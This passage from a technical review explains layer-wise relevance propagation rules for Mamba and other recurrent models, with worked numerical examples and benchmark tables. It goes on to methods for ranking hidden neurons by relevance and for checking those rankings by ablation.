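| State after word 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
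| Relevance of the state after word 2 | 2.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Relevance of the state after word 1 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Relevance of word 2's write | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

A heatmap with one row for the channel would show 1.4 in both columns, as if the second word had no effect. A heatmap with one row per state entry would show that the second word changed both entries and that its effects on the target cancelled out.

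The example holds the coefficients fixed in the backward pass, so a state entry passes relevance only to its own previous value and to the channel's current input. For relevance that enters at one output, the LSTM formula for the decay of early writes is then exact within the layer, with Ā in place of the forget gate. Channels still exchange information through the linear maps between layers and through the coefficients, because each channel's coefficients depend on the inputs of all channels.

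### MambaLRP's three rules

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from gradient × input and found three places where the total relevance changes as it propagates backward. For each, they rewrote the forward equation so that gradient × input conserves relevance. In the equations below, the backward pass treats any expression in square brackets as a constant.

```
SiLU activation   y  = x · [σ(x)]
state update      hₜ = [Āₜ] · hₜ₋₁ + [B̄ₜ] · xₜ
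                  yₜ = [Cₜ] · hₜ
output gate       y  = ½ · a · b + ½ · [a · b]
```

Mamba uses the SiLU activation, x · σ(x), where an LSTM would use tanh. Gradient × input includes the effect of x on the sigmoid, which adds σ′(x) · x² to the relevance. For x = 2, the output is 1.76 but gradient × input gives 2.18, and for x = −1, the output is −0.27 but gradient × input gives −0.07. Holding the sigmoid constant passes the output's relevance to the input unchanged, as LRP already does for tanh.

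**The state update.** The current input affects the state directly and also through the coefficients. Gradient × input adds both effects, so the total no longer matches. MambaLRP freezes the coefficients, which amounts to applying the signal-take-all rule to the memory. The relevance of one channel's memory and input is then

```
R(hₜ₋₁[n]) = ( Cₜ₋₁[n] · hₜ₋₁[n] / yₜ₋₁ ) · R(yₜ₋₁)  +  ( Āₜ[n] · hₜ₋₁[n] / hₜ[n] ) · R(hₜ[n])
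R(xₜ)      = Σₙ ( B̄ₜ[n] · xₜ / hₜ[n] ) · R(hₜ[n])
```

A state entry receives relevance from the output at the same time step and from its own later value, as an LSTM's cell state does.

Each Mamba block has an output gate, which multiplies the memory's output by a signal computed from the block's input. As with an LSTM's gates, gradient × input assigns the product's full relevance to both factors, which doubles the total, so MambaLRP assigns half of that relevance to each factor.

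This is the half rule that did badly on LSTMs, where it takes half of the memory's relevance at every time step. In Mamba, relevance crosses the output gate once per block, however long the text is. The second signal also passes through a SiLU rather than a sigmoid, so it can take large values and may carry content of its own. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues assigned all the relevance to the memory's output instead, their faithfulness score fell from 1.98 to 1.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 3.59 on images.

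The choice of rule matters less for ranking units in the last block than those scores suggest, because the half rule halves the relevance of every channel's memory there without changing the channels' order. In earlier blocks the order can change, because relevance reaches them by different routes.

The remaining layers need few new rules. The normalisation layers divide each vector by its overall size, and MambaLRP holds this divisor constant. In the convolution layers of image models, it also uses a variant of LRP that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues saw no clear benefit from this variant in language models and used the basic rule there. The whole method takes one forward and one backward pass.

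### How well MambaLRP ranks words and image patches

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets. These were film reviews (SST-2), short biographies labelled by medical occupation (Medical BIOS), sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other (SNLI), and tweets labelled by emotion. They also used Vision Mamba, an image classifier, on ImageNet.

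The evaluation replaced inputs in order of relevance, as in the word-deletion tests on LSTMs, but recorded the logit of the predicted class instead of accuracy. The score is the area between the curves for replacing the least relevant inputs first and replacing the most relevant first, so higher is better. Because the score is in logit units, it can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets. The text results below are for the largest model.

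| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient × input | −0.04 | −1.43 | 0.08 | −1.53 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 4.31 | 1.22 |
| MambaAttr | 0.34 | 5.33 | 0.34 | 3.85 | 2.68 |
| Basic LRP | 0.82 | 5.31 | 0.73 | 5.09 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 0.90 | 5.64 | 4.72 |

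MambaAttr rewrites the recurrent computation as a kind of attention and then explains that attention. Basic LRP uses the ordinary rules for linear and normalisation layers, without the three changes.

MambaLRP scored highest on every dataset and at every model size. Gradient × input was a reasonable method for LSTMs, but on Mamba it did no better than a random order on some datasets and much worse on others. A Mamba model has many more layers, and each adds its own conservation errors.

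Removing one rule at a time shows which matters most.

| Rules in use | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the output gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Without the state update rule | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Freezing the coefficients accounts for most of the improvement. But this test compared freezing with the plain gradient, which breaks conservation, so the result doesn't show that the coefficients should receive no relevance.

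Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used MambaLRP to study how far back in a text Mamba uses information. They had the 130-million-parameter model generate ten more tokens (words or parts of words) for each of 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The most relevant tokens were mostly among the last few, but some came from across the whole text. In one example, the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and MambaLRP highlighted dates far back in the text.

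In a separate test, they hid a passkey in repetitive filler text and compared its position with those of the most relevant tokens. When an instruction-tuned model retrieved the passkey, MambaLRP located it across several text lengths and passkey depths. This is a useful check because the model could hardly have produced the passkey without using it.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, used MambaLRP to produce heatmaps for Vision Mamba and compared them with records of where people looked in the same images. The heatmaps overlapped strongly with human gaze in medical images, but in natural images their intensities followed a different pattern. As with the words that a person marked in newsgroup posts, agreement with people doesn't show whether the heatmaps describe the model accurately.

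All of these tests concern the relevance of inputs. MambaLRP's equations assign a relevance to every state entry, but only as an intermediate step in computing the relevance of words or patches. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not rank state entries or channels, or test the effect of removing the highest-ranked ones.

### What freezing the coefficients leaves out

Suppose a Mamba channel's state is 2.0 after the praise in "The film is charming", and the next word is "but". For "but", the model computes a coefficient Ā of 0.1, which reduces the state to 0.2, and adds nothing new. If this new state is the target, MambaLRP assigns 0.2 to the earlier words and nothing to "but", even though "but" reduced the state by 1.8.

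The omission also affects units. A channel's input helps set the step sizes and the other coefficients throughout the layer, so one channel can cause another to keep or erase its memory. With frozen coefficients, the first channel receives no relevance for this effect. A ranking would put the channel that stored the praise near the top and could leave out the one that responded to "but".

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint awaiting peer review, proposes a way to give selection its own share of the relevance. The method applies to VMamba, an image model that scans a picture in four directions. It explains the difference between the logits for the actual image and a reference image, such as random noise. Each internal value is computed for both images, and a factor receives relevance only if its value differs between the two.

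For a product a · b, write a₀ and b₀ for the reference values and Δa and Δb for the changes. The rule is

```
R(a) = b₀ · Δa + ½ · Δa · Δb
R(b) = a₀ · Δb + ½ · Δa · Δb
```

Each factor gets the effect of changing it alone, plus half of the effect that arises only when both change. In the earlier example, suppose the coefficient is 0.9 and the memory is 1.0 under the reference.

| | Reference | Actual | MambaLRP | MambaLIFT |
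|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Ā | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Old memory | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The coefficient now has a large negative relevance because it erased most of a memory that would otherwise have been kept. The two shares add up to −0.7, the difference between the product's actual and reference values.

Two of the product rules for LSTMs are special cases of this one. If the gate has the same value as in the reference, the signal gets all the relevance, as under signal-take-all. If both reference values are zero, each factor gets half. Choosing between those rules can therefore be seen as choosing which reference to compare the actual computation with.

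In VMamba, the value a channel writes is the product of the step size, the coefficient B and the input. MambaLIFT divides each two-way interaction equally between the two factors involved, and the three-way interaction equally among all three. Each factor's share is then its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the factors could change. This holds for the single product, not for the whole network.

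The method gives separate totals for selection, for content that the input writes to the state, and for a direct path that skips the state. It also measures how much relevance passes through memory, meaning that the model reads it out at least one step after it entered.

### Whether crediting selection helps

Kakati and Puhan compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images they had not used for tuning. They replaced pixels with the average colour and measured the area between the curves, much as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did. On the smaller of two VMamba models, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP scored 3.88. On the larger, they scored 3.81 and 3.72. When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred version, the methods scored nearly the same.

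Even the small advantage may have little to do with selection, since MambaLIFT averages its results over four noise images as references. With the average colour as its only reference and the same convolution setting as MambaLRP, it scored 3.82 on the tuning images, against MambaLRP's 3.85. Freezing the coefficients therefore seems to make input rankings only slightly worse, if at all, at least in these image models.

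The choice of reference strongly affects the heatmaps. Heatmaps made with an average-colour reference and with a black one had a rank correlation of only 0.11, although the average logit differences were almost the same (8.94 and 8.93). Kakati and Puhan worked only with images, and language models have no obvious counterpart to a plain-colour image. An analyst would have to choose a neutral sentence or embedding and check whether the ranking depends on it.

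Using a reference helps with biases, because a constant cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. On the smaller VMamba model, MambaLRP's scores differed from the logit by a median of 31 per cent, because constants in the normalisation, convolution and other layers absorbed relevance, while MambaLIFT's scores matched its own target almost exactly.

Exact conservation is still a weak check. Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced four faults into their program, and one of them, an error in the slope of the SiLU function, left conservation intact. They caught it by checking whether the method approaches the ordinary gradient when the reference is very close to the actual image. They also tried other rules for carrying relevance back through the memory. One rule used the reference value of Ā instead of the midpoint between its reference and actual values. It still conserved total relevance,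 but its heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the originals.

In their most informative experiment for hidden units, they replaced one mechanism in one block with its reference value, recomputed the logit and compared the drop with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to that mechanism.

| Mechanism | Rank correlation between relevance and logit drop |
|---|---|
| Selection, all coefficients together | −0.09 |
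| Step size alone | 0.25 |
| Memory | −0.11 |
| Content written to the state | 0.29 |
| Direct path that skips the state | 0.06 |
| Whole recurrent branch | 0.24 |

These correlations are weak, and those for selection and memory are slightly negative. Across the whole network, memory accounted for 30 per cent of the logit difference on average, but removing its effect everywhere raised the logit.

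Kakati and Puhan attribute the difficulty to interactions. The effect of replacing the whole recurrent branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of the separate replacements. The effects of large changes do not have to add up to the total, as relevance shares do. For very small changes, relevance and effect agreed to within about 0.14 per cent.

The experiment tested whole mechanisms in an image model with one state entry per channel and no output gate. It doesn't measure how well relevance ranks single units in a language model, but it is a reason not to assume that a unit's relevance predicts the effect of removing it.

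### Measuring influence without a target

Control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system over time, offers a different approach. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, apply a measure called the Influence Score to Mamba. It adds up how strongly a token could affect its own output and every later output of the same layer. In the notation used above, the score for the token at position k is

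```
Influence(k) = |Cₖ · B̄ₖ|  +  Σ_{j>k} |Cⱼ · Āⱼ · … · Āₖ₊₁ · B̄ₖ|
```

The formula calculates how much of what a token writes to the memory reaches each later output after decay. Mabrok and Zafari's printed version omits the last decay factor, Āⱼ, so it applies no decay to a token's influence on the next output. Their program uses the absolute values of the coefficients and sums the state entries.

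The relevance of a write under MambaLRP has nearly the same form as the Influence Score, but it also multiplies each term by the actual input and by the relevance per unit of output at position j, and it keeps the signs. Because the Influence Score leaves out all three, it measures how much a token could matter to a layer's later outputs in general, and its value is the same whether the analyst wants to explain "are", "is" or the difference between them. Both methods treat the coefficients as fixed, so they miss the effects of selection.

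Mabrok and Zafari computed the score for one model with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion, one of them trained on a more carefully filtered dataset. The average score was between 6 and 11 times higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third. The average was also higher when the important part of a prompt came at the end than at the start (282 against 254 in the model trained on the more carefully filtered dataset). Typing errors raised the score in the smallest model by about 6 per cent.

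Higher scores in later layers do not necessarily mean that those layers matter more to the prediction, because layers can use different scales for their values. The paper's abstract reports that scores were higher for content words than for function words such as "the" only in the model with filtered data, but its results section reports this for all three models. Mabrok and Zafari did not remove high-scoring tokens to see whether the output changed.

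An analyst could score each state entry separately instead of adding the entries up, which might help to find those that hold information for a long time. Ranking units for a chosen output would require the input values, the signs and a target, which would make the score a relevance calculation.

### RWKV, xLSTM and linear attention

Among newer recurrent language models, RWKV and gated linear attention also update their memory linearly, and xLSTM extends the LSTM with new gates and a larger memory. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that their rules should apply to models with similar components, citing RWKV, Mamba-2 and two others, but did not test this. A brief search found no LRP rules specific to RWKV, xLSTM or gated linear attention.

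It is possible to see what MambaLRP's approach would do in such a model. A gated linear-attention layer stores a table of numbers and updates it with each word:

```
memory   Sₜ = αₜ · Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ
output   oₜ = Sₜ qₜ
```

The value vₜ is the content to store, the key kₜ determines where in the table it goes, the query qₜ determines what the layer reads, and the factor αₜ controls forgetting. These play the same roles as Mamba's input, B̄, C and Ā, respectively, so freezing the coefficients would give all the relevance to the values and none to the keys or queries. Each cell of the table would be a unit, so a heatmap would need either a row for every cell or some way of grouping them.

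Whether this works well is an open question. If the query at a verb retrieves the stored grammatical number of the verb's subject, the match between query and key largely determines what the layer reads. Freezing both would still show which stored value the layer read, but not why it read that value.

A more general approach is to write rules for basic operations instead of whole layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) does this with a program called DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training neural networks already records these operations to compute gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow that record backwards.

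The record lacks some values that LRP needs. For example, the software does not store the numbers added in a sum, because the sum's gradient doesn't depend on them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backwards until it can recover the missing numbers, and then completes the division.

Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models and found rules for 99.92 per cent of the recorded operations. Mamba-130M was the only recurrent language model among them, with 3,397 of its 3,421 operations covered. The other 24 were all the same variant of an operation that splits an array, and Lee and Millan Arias say a rule for it would be easy to add. They tested the faithfulness of the explanations only on transformers and one convolutional image network.

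A program with a rule for every operation may still have rules that don't suit a memory. In their example for addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance according to the absolute size of each term, the rule that Bach and colleagues used to show that conservation alone is not enough. If a unit keeps 1.8 of its old memory and writes −0.2, this rule would give the write a tenth of the relevance, with the same sign as the rest, even though the write lowers the total. Anyone using such a program on a recurrent model should check how it divides sums and products, since the rule for products also determines whether selection receives any relevance.

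### Hybrids with attention

Some newer language models alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. An analyst can use Mamba's rules in the recurrent layers and a transformer's rules in the attention layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains that transformers require additional rules for products and normalisation layers, which also needed special handling in Mamba. None of the 15 models that Lee and Millan Arias checked was such a hybrid.

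An attention layer multiplies each earlier word's value vector by a weight that sets how much the model attends to that word. Lee and Millan Arias describe AttnLRP, a method by Achtibat and colleagues that assigns half of the product's relevance to the values and half to the weights. The weights' share then passes back through the softmax that produced them. In their own test on an image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias instead sent relevance only through the values.

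In a hybrid model, this choice affects the comparison between layers. If attention weights receive relevance but Mamba's coefficients do not, the attention layers get credit for selecting which words to use, while the recurrent layers get none for selecting what to keep in their state. A ranking of units across the whole model could then favour the attention layers merely because of the rules. Treating both as constants, or assigning relevance to both, would make the scores easier to compare.

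## Turning relevance scores into a ranking of neurons

The backward pass gives every unit a separate relevance at each word. A ranking needs a single score for each unit, and it usually has to cover many sentences. The analyst can get there as follows:

1. Choose a target and a set of prompts, which are the texts the model reads before making the prediction.
2. Choose which value of each unit to score and at which word, for example the cell state at the preposition after the subject.
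3. Run the forward and backward passes on each prompt and record every unit's relevance with its sign.
4. Do the same for a matched prompt without the behaviour, such as "The key on the table", and subtract its scores.
5. Put the prompts on a common scale and average each unit's scores over them.
6. Sort the units and report both ends of the list.

Each of these choices can change which unit comes first, so the analyst should report them along with the ranking.

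### Cell state, output or write

Under the signal-take-all rule, a unit's cell state and output have the same relevance at the last step. They can differ a lot at earlier steps, because the cell state also receives relevance through the unit's own memory.

Suppose a unit stores the plural number of "keys" and keeps its output gate closed until "table", the last word before the verb. At "on" and "the", its outputs and their relevance are close to zero, but its cell states may be highly relevant. Ranking by output at either word would miss this unit because it is not yet passing information to other units. Ranking by cell state also includes units that are only storing information.

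The relevance of a write covers only what the unit added at that step. The analyst can score the writes at "keys" to find the units that stored the plural there, and the cell states at "on" or "the" to find the units that still held it later.

Prompts differ in length, so the analyst should match words by role rather than position. Hao's templates make this easy because every sentence of a given type has the same grammatical parts in the same order.

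### Adding relevance over time

The earlier trace of two units shows how much the choice of time step matters. Unit A kept all of its memory at each step, unit B kept half, and the target was 1.2. The same trace supports four different rankings:

| Score | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell state at the last step | 0.8 | 0.4 | Which unit contributed more to the output in the end? |
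| Cell state at step 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Which unit's memory at step 2 supplied more of the target, before any later writes? |
| Cell states added over all steps | 2.0 | 2.0 | Which unit held more relevance for longer? |
| Absolute relevance of writes, added over all steps | 0.8 | 2.0 | Which unit's writes moved the target more, in either direction? |

Neuron B ranks first at step 2, but neuron A ranks first at the last step because B's final write removed much of what B's memory would have contributed. B also ranks first when neurons are ranked by the absolute values of their writes, since its writes of 0.8 and −0.8 both count in full even though they cancel.

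The tie in the third row comes from counting the same relevance repeatedly. Conservation holds at each moment but not for the sum over several, and here the cell states add up to 4.0 instead of 1.2. A's first write stays in memory for three steps, so the sum counts it three times:

```
A:  3 × 0.6  +  2 × 0    +  1 × 0.2     =  2.0
B:  3 × 0.4  +  2 × 0.8  +  1 × (−0.8)  =  2.0
```

Suppose we added a fourth step at which both units kept their memories and wrote nothing. The output would be the same, but A would rank first, with a sum of 2.8 to the other unit's 2.4. Averaging over time has the same problem, because it divides both sums by the same number of steps.

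Adding the signed relevance of the writes gives 0.8 and 0.4, the same values as at the last step. This sum works in the trace because no write there feeds into another. In a standard LSTM, one unit's write can depend on another unit's earlier output, so the sum can count relevance twice. A safer sum includes only the relevance that each candidate passes to the current word and to its bias, since that relevance leaves the layer and can't be counted again. If the memory starts at zero, these shares add up to the target over all units and steps, apart from the effect of the stabilizers. They show which units the content entered through, although other units may have stored it afterwards.

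*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem in terms of paths. A path runs from an input to the output through one neuron in each layer, and a neuron's relevance is the total relevance of the paths through it. No path passes through two neurons in the same layer, so adding scores within a layer counts no path twice. Adding scores across layers, or across the time steps of an unrolled network, counts the same paths more than once.

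One solution is to count a path's relevance only once for each unit it passes through, even if it passes through that unit at several time steps. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* does something similar for events, giving each event the total relevance of the paths through its associated neurons. Xiong and colleagues propose another solution, dividing each path's relevance evenly among the neurons on it, but leave it for future study. In the trace, every path stays within one unit, so both solutions give 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, provided the second divides relevance only among the cell states.

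Xiong and colleagues also tested scoring a group of neurons in different layers by adding up their relevances. They measured how much the effect of removing the neurons in two layers together differed from the effects of removing them separately. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, this measure had a correlation of 0.46 with the summed relevances and 0.95 with the relevance of paths through both sets of neurons. For three layers, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.45. The test favours the path scores because it measures interactions, which summed scores are not designed to capture. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat the sum of several neurons' scores as their joint importance.

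Comparing time steps also needs care, because the units' total relevance changes from step to step (1.0, 1.8 and 1.2 in the trace). Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2022) describe this in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Echo State Networks applied to Earth System Variability*. Their recurrent network detects El Niño from maps of sea surface temperature, which it reads one column at a time. Each column takes a share of the relevance, and only the rest passes back to earlier steps. Whatever remains at the start goes to the first column, so they added a dummy column to absorb it. They studied the relevance of inputs, but the same loss makes the early part of a hidden-unit heatmap paler.

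Dividing each step's scores by the target keeps this change visible, whereas dividing them by the units' total at that step would hide it. With the target as the divisor, the scores at step 2 are 0.5 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.5 for the later writes, which add up to 1.

### The last step needs no backward pass

In the top layer at the last step, the relevance of a unit is simply its output times its readout weight:

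```
R(h_T[k]) = h_T[k] · Σₙ wₙ V[n,k]
```

For "are" minus "is", the sum is the unit's weight to "are" minus its weight to "is". The analyst can compute the ranking from the forward pass alone, and gradient × input gives the same one. All four product rules also produce it, because relevance has not yet reached a gate, so their agreement is not evidence that the ranking is right. LRP adds information only at earlier time steps and in lower layers, where a unit affects the target through other values.

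*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* plotted whole sentences using the final outputs, reweighted by these last-step scores. Without the reweighting, the plot looked much like one made by averaging the word embeddings.

The target was each sentence's true class, and this choice influenced the plots. With a linear readout, a unit's relevance is its output h times its weight w to the target class, so multiplying by the output again gives w · h². The sign of this product depends only on the weight, so all sentences with the same label have the same pattern of signs. Even random outputs would therefore separate by class to some extent.

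### Signed or absolute scores

Averaging signed scores can hide an important unit if the target is always "are" minus "is". A unit that tracks the subject's number supports "are" after plural subjects and "is" after singular ones, so its positive and negative scores can cancel out, while the scores of a unit that always supports "are" do not.

| Target | Unit | Plural subject | Singular subject | Average |
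|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" minus "is" | Tracks number | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "are" minus "is" | Always supports "are" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct minus wrong form | Tracks number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct minus wrong form | Always supports "are" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

To find the units responsible for agreement, the analyst should use the output for the correct form minus the output for the wrong one as the target. Absolute scores would not distinguish these units, because both units' absolute scores would average 1 under either target.

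Absolute scores can find units that matter in either direction, which may include units that interfere with the behaviour. But when absolute scores are summed, positive and negative noise accumulates instead of cancelling. It is usually clearer to keep the signs and report the most positive and most negative units separately.

### Subtracting matched prompts

Some units have high relevance whenever a verb is due or a sentence begins with "The". Subtracting each unit's relevance on a matched prompt helps to remove these units from the ranking. For "The keys on the table", the natural match is "The key on the table", with "are" minus "is" as the target for both. A unit with a relevance of 0.9 on both prompts then scores zero. A unit with 0.3 after "keys" and −0.5 after "key" scores 0.8, so it ranks higher even though its relevance on the original prompt was lower.

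In the top layer at the last step, this difference is exactly the unit's contribution to the change in the target, because the readout weights are the same for both prompts. At earlier steps, it is harder to interpret because it compares two backward passes that divided relevance in different proportions. A large difference may come from a near-cancellation in just one of the prompts.

*Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) built the comparison into the attribution method. The method takes the midpoint between the embeddings of the singular and plural nouns as a number-neutral subject. It then averages gradients between this midpoint and the actual noun, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. The resulting scores add up to the change in the target that the noun's number causes. But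 the midpoint usually doesn't correspond to any English word, so part of the calculation uses inputs that the model never saw in training.

### Scaling and averaging over prompts

If the analyst averages raw scores, prompts with large logits or logit differences count the most. Dividing each score by the target can skew the average even more. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 on a prompt where the target is 4. On a second prompt, the unit has a relevance of 1 and another unit has −0.9, so the target is 0.1. Dividing by the target gives 0.5 for the first prompt and 10 for the second, so the average mostly reflects the second prompt, on which the model was almost undecided.

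If the target is negative, dividing by it also reverses every unit's sign. Xiong and colleagues avoid zero and negative totals by requiring the starting relevance to have a positive sum. A logit difference doesn't always meet this condition, because it is negative whenever the model gives the wrong verb the higher logit.

A safer divisor is the sum of the units' absolute relevances. In the example, this gives the unit 0.5 on one prompt and 0.53 on the other. For a matched pair, the analyst should first subtract one prompt's relevances from the other's, then divide by a single number for the pair. Otherwise the two prompts have different scales, and the subtraction may create a difference that was not in the original relevances.

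Another option is to average ranks. Lu and colleagues score a unit by the probability that its attribution exceeds that of another randomly chosen unit on a randomly chosen sentence. This prevents any single sentence from dominating the score, but it ignores how much the attributions differ. Lu and colleagues therefore also report how much of the total positive or negative attribution each main route carries.

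An average relevance should come with a measure of spread. For word pairs such as "not good", *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* reports an average relevance of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 over 213 samples. Reporting both figures would be useful for hidden units too, because a unit with a relevance of 0.1 on each of 100 prompts has the same average as a unit with a relevance of 10 on one prompt and zero on the rest, but only the first is part of a regular mechanism.

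The analyst should also decide how to handle wrong predictions. *Explainability* (2021), a study of fault detection in chemical plants, averages relevance only over correctly classified samples before ranking the network's input variables. Hao separates correct from incorrect predictions and shows that the subject and the other noun usually had more similar relevance when the model chose the wrong verb form. Ranking hidden units separately for each group could reveal units that contribute to mistakes, which an average over correct predictions would miss.

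### Drawing and reading the heatmap

A heatmap helps show whether a unit's average score comes from a sensible pattern. White should stand for zero, with one colour for positive relevance, another for negative, and the same range on both sides.

In a heatmap of the trace's cell states, A's row would be nearly even, while B's would be darkest in the middle because B lost most of its contribution at the last step. A heatmap of B's writes (0.4, 0.8 and −0.8) would show that loss. Both heatmaps are worth drawing, because the one for cell states shows where relevance was held and the one for writes shows where it came in.

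A few extreme values can make the rest of a heatmap look white. Before limiting the colour range, the analyst should check the stored values behind these extremes. If large positive and negative shares come from dividing the relevance of a near-zero cell state, they probably reflect a near-cancellation. The analyst can then cap the range, for example at the 99th percentile of absolute relevance, and mark the heatmap cells that exceed it.

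Sorting the rows by score makes the important units easier to find, but it would make even random scores look orderly. Including some randomly chosen units gives readers something to compare the top ones with.

LXT, a software library that applies LRP to transformers, includes an example called *Latent Feature Attribution* that shows how to record and plot relevance inside a model. The code replaces ordinary gradients with LRP scores and attaches a small function to each layer to copy the scores during the backward pass. It is used to explain why TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, predicts "dogs" after a sentence about cats and dogs followed by "My cats love to play with my". In the first layers, relevance falls on a marker for the start of the text, on part of the word "cats" and on "dogs". The final "my" has the highest relevance. In later layers, the start marker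 has negative relevance.

LXT provides a score for every neuron, but the example sums these scores at each token, so its heatmap, with tokens as rows and layers as columns, doesn't rank neurons. The example also divides the values in each layer by the largest absolute value in that layer, so colours cannot be compared between layers. For a recurrent network, the analyst would keep the neurons' scores separate, record them at every time step and use one scale for the whole heatmap.

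### Checking whether the ranking is stable

A simple check of the ranking is to split the prompts in half, rank the units on each half and count how many of the top 20 appear in both lists. With 650 units, two random lists would share 0.6 units on average, so an overlap of 15 would be far above chance. The halves should use different nouns and verbs, because test sentences built from templates are often nearly identical and a random split could give a high overlap for that reason alone.

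A rank correlation over all 650 units is less useful because hundreds of them may have almost no relevance, and their order can change without affecting the conclusions. The top positive and top negative units need separate checks, since one list may be more stable than the other.

The ranking can also depend on the stabilizer. At step 2 of the trace, B leads A by 1.2 to 0.6, but B's score comes from dividing by a final memory of only 0.1. If the analyst uses a stabilizer of 0.2 when dividing the final cell states' relevance, B's score falls to 0.4 and A's to 0.48, so A ranks first. As *Explainability* notes, a larger stabilizer leaves only the most salient factors. If a unit's rank depends heavily on the stabilizer, the analyst should check whether its memory was close to zero.

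Changing the product rule can affect some rankings and not others. In the trace, the half rule reduces the scores at step 2 to 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so B still ranks first. But it reduces the relevance of older memories more, so the sums over time become 1.25 for A and 1.1 for B, which breaks the tie in A's favour. In a standard LSTM, the half rule can also change the order within a single step, because it gives relevance to units that act through gates. A unit that ranks high only under the half rule, like the a counter in Hao's hand-built network, may be worth investigating for that reason. Showing the rankings side by side is therefore more informative than averaging them.

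A ranking that is stable across both halves of the data can still be wrong. If a rule assigns no relevance to a unit that opens an important gate, that unit will rank too low in both halves.

### Published rankings of hidden units

The conclusion of *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* listed finding important hidden neurons as a future use of LRP. A brief search found no later study that used LRP to rank the units of a recurrent network. Xiong and colleagues apply their method to a recurrent network, but they rank its input features.

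Outside recurrent networks, researchers have used LRP to decide which units to remove. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) repeatedly removes the least relevant units from a network and retrains it if necessary. *Explain to Not Forget* (2022) ranks units on a small random sample of data, removes the lowest until accuracy drops by a set amount, and protects the remaining units when the network learns a new task. Both methods rely mainly on the bottom of the ranking being right, whereas an analyst explaining a behaviour needs the top to be right.

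The closest example for a recurrent language model is the gradient-based study by Lu and colleagues. They used the same kind of model as Hao, and their target was the model's output for the correct verb form minus its output for the wrong one. They first traced the influence of the subject's grammatical number along different routes through the gates, candidates and memories. The strongest route ran through the candidates into memory and stayed in the second layer's memory until the verb. They then divided this route's influence among that layer's 650 units, which avoids double counting because each path stays in one unit's memory.

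Units 125 and 337 consistently ranked highest for the influence of the subject, each outranking a randomly chosen unit at least 97 per cent of the time in every type of sentence reported. Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two units by ablation. When another noun of the opposite number stood between a singular subject and the verb, these units ranked near the bottom for that noun's influence. A signed ranking should put units that carry evidence for the wrong verb form there, so both ends of the list are worth reporting.

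The route that Lu and colleagues identified never passes through a gate, so signal-take-all would also propagate relevance along it. This gives some support to using that rule for agreement, but the route carried only part of the influence. Its share of the positive attribution fell from 47 per cent in simple sentences to 7 per cent in the longest type for singular subjects, and from 33 to 3 per cent for plural subjects. The rest was spread over as many as 41,560 other paths, some of which pass through gates.

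Even a reliable ranking does not reveal what concept its top neurons have learned. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of methods for studying individual neurons, notes this limit of attribution and suggests also searching a large collection of text for passages that activate those neurons. Lu and colleagues' number-neutral subject already narrows what units 125 and 337 could represent, because it isolates the effect of grammatical number. An LRP ranking of the same 650 units, with the same target and sentences, would show whether relevance picks out the same two.

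## Testing a ranking by changing the neurons

Analysts usually rank units to find out which ones the behaviour depends on, but a unit's relevance may differ from the effect of removing it. Ablation tests that effect directly. The analyst replaces a unit's value with zero or its average, reruns the model and measures how the target changes.

### When relevance equals the effect of ablation

In the three-step trace, units A and B both have a cell state of 0.6 at step 2, but their relevances are 0.6 and 1.2. Setting either state to zero lowers the target by exactly that unit's relevance.

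| Change at step 2 | Final state of A | Final state of B | Target | Fall in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 | – |
| A's state set to zero | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B's state set to zero | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
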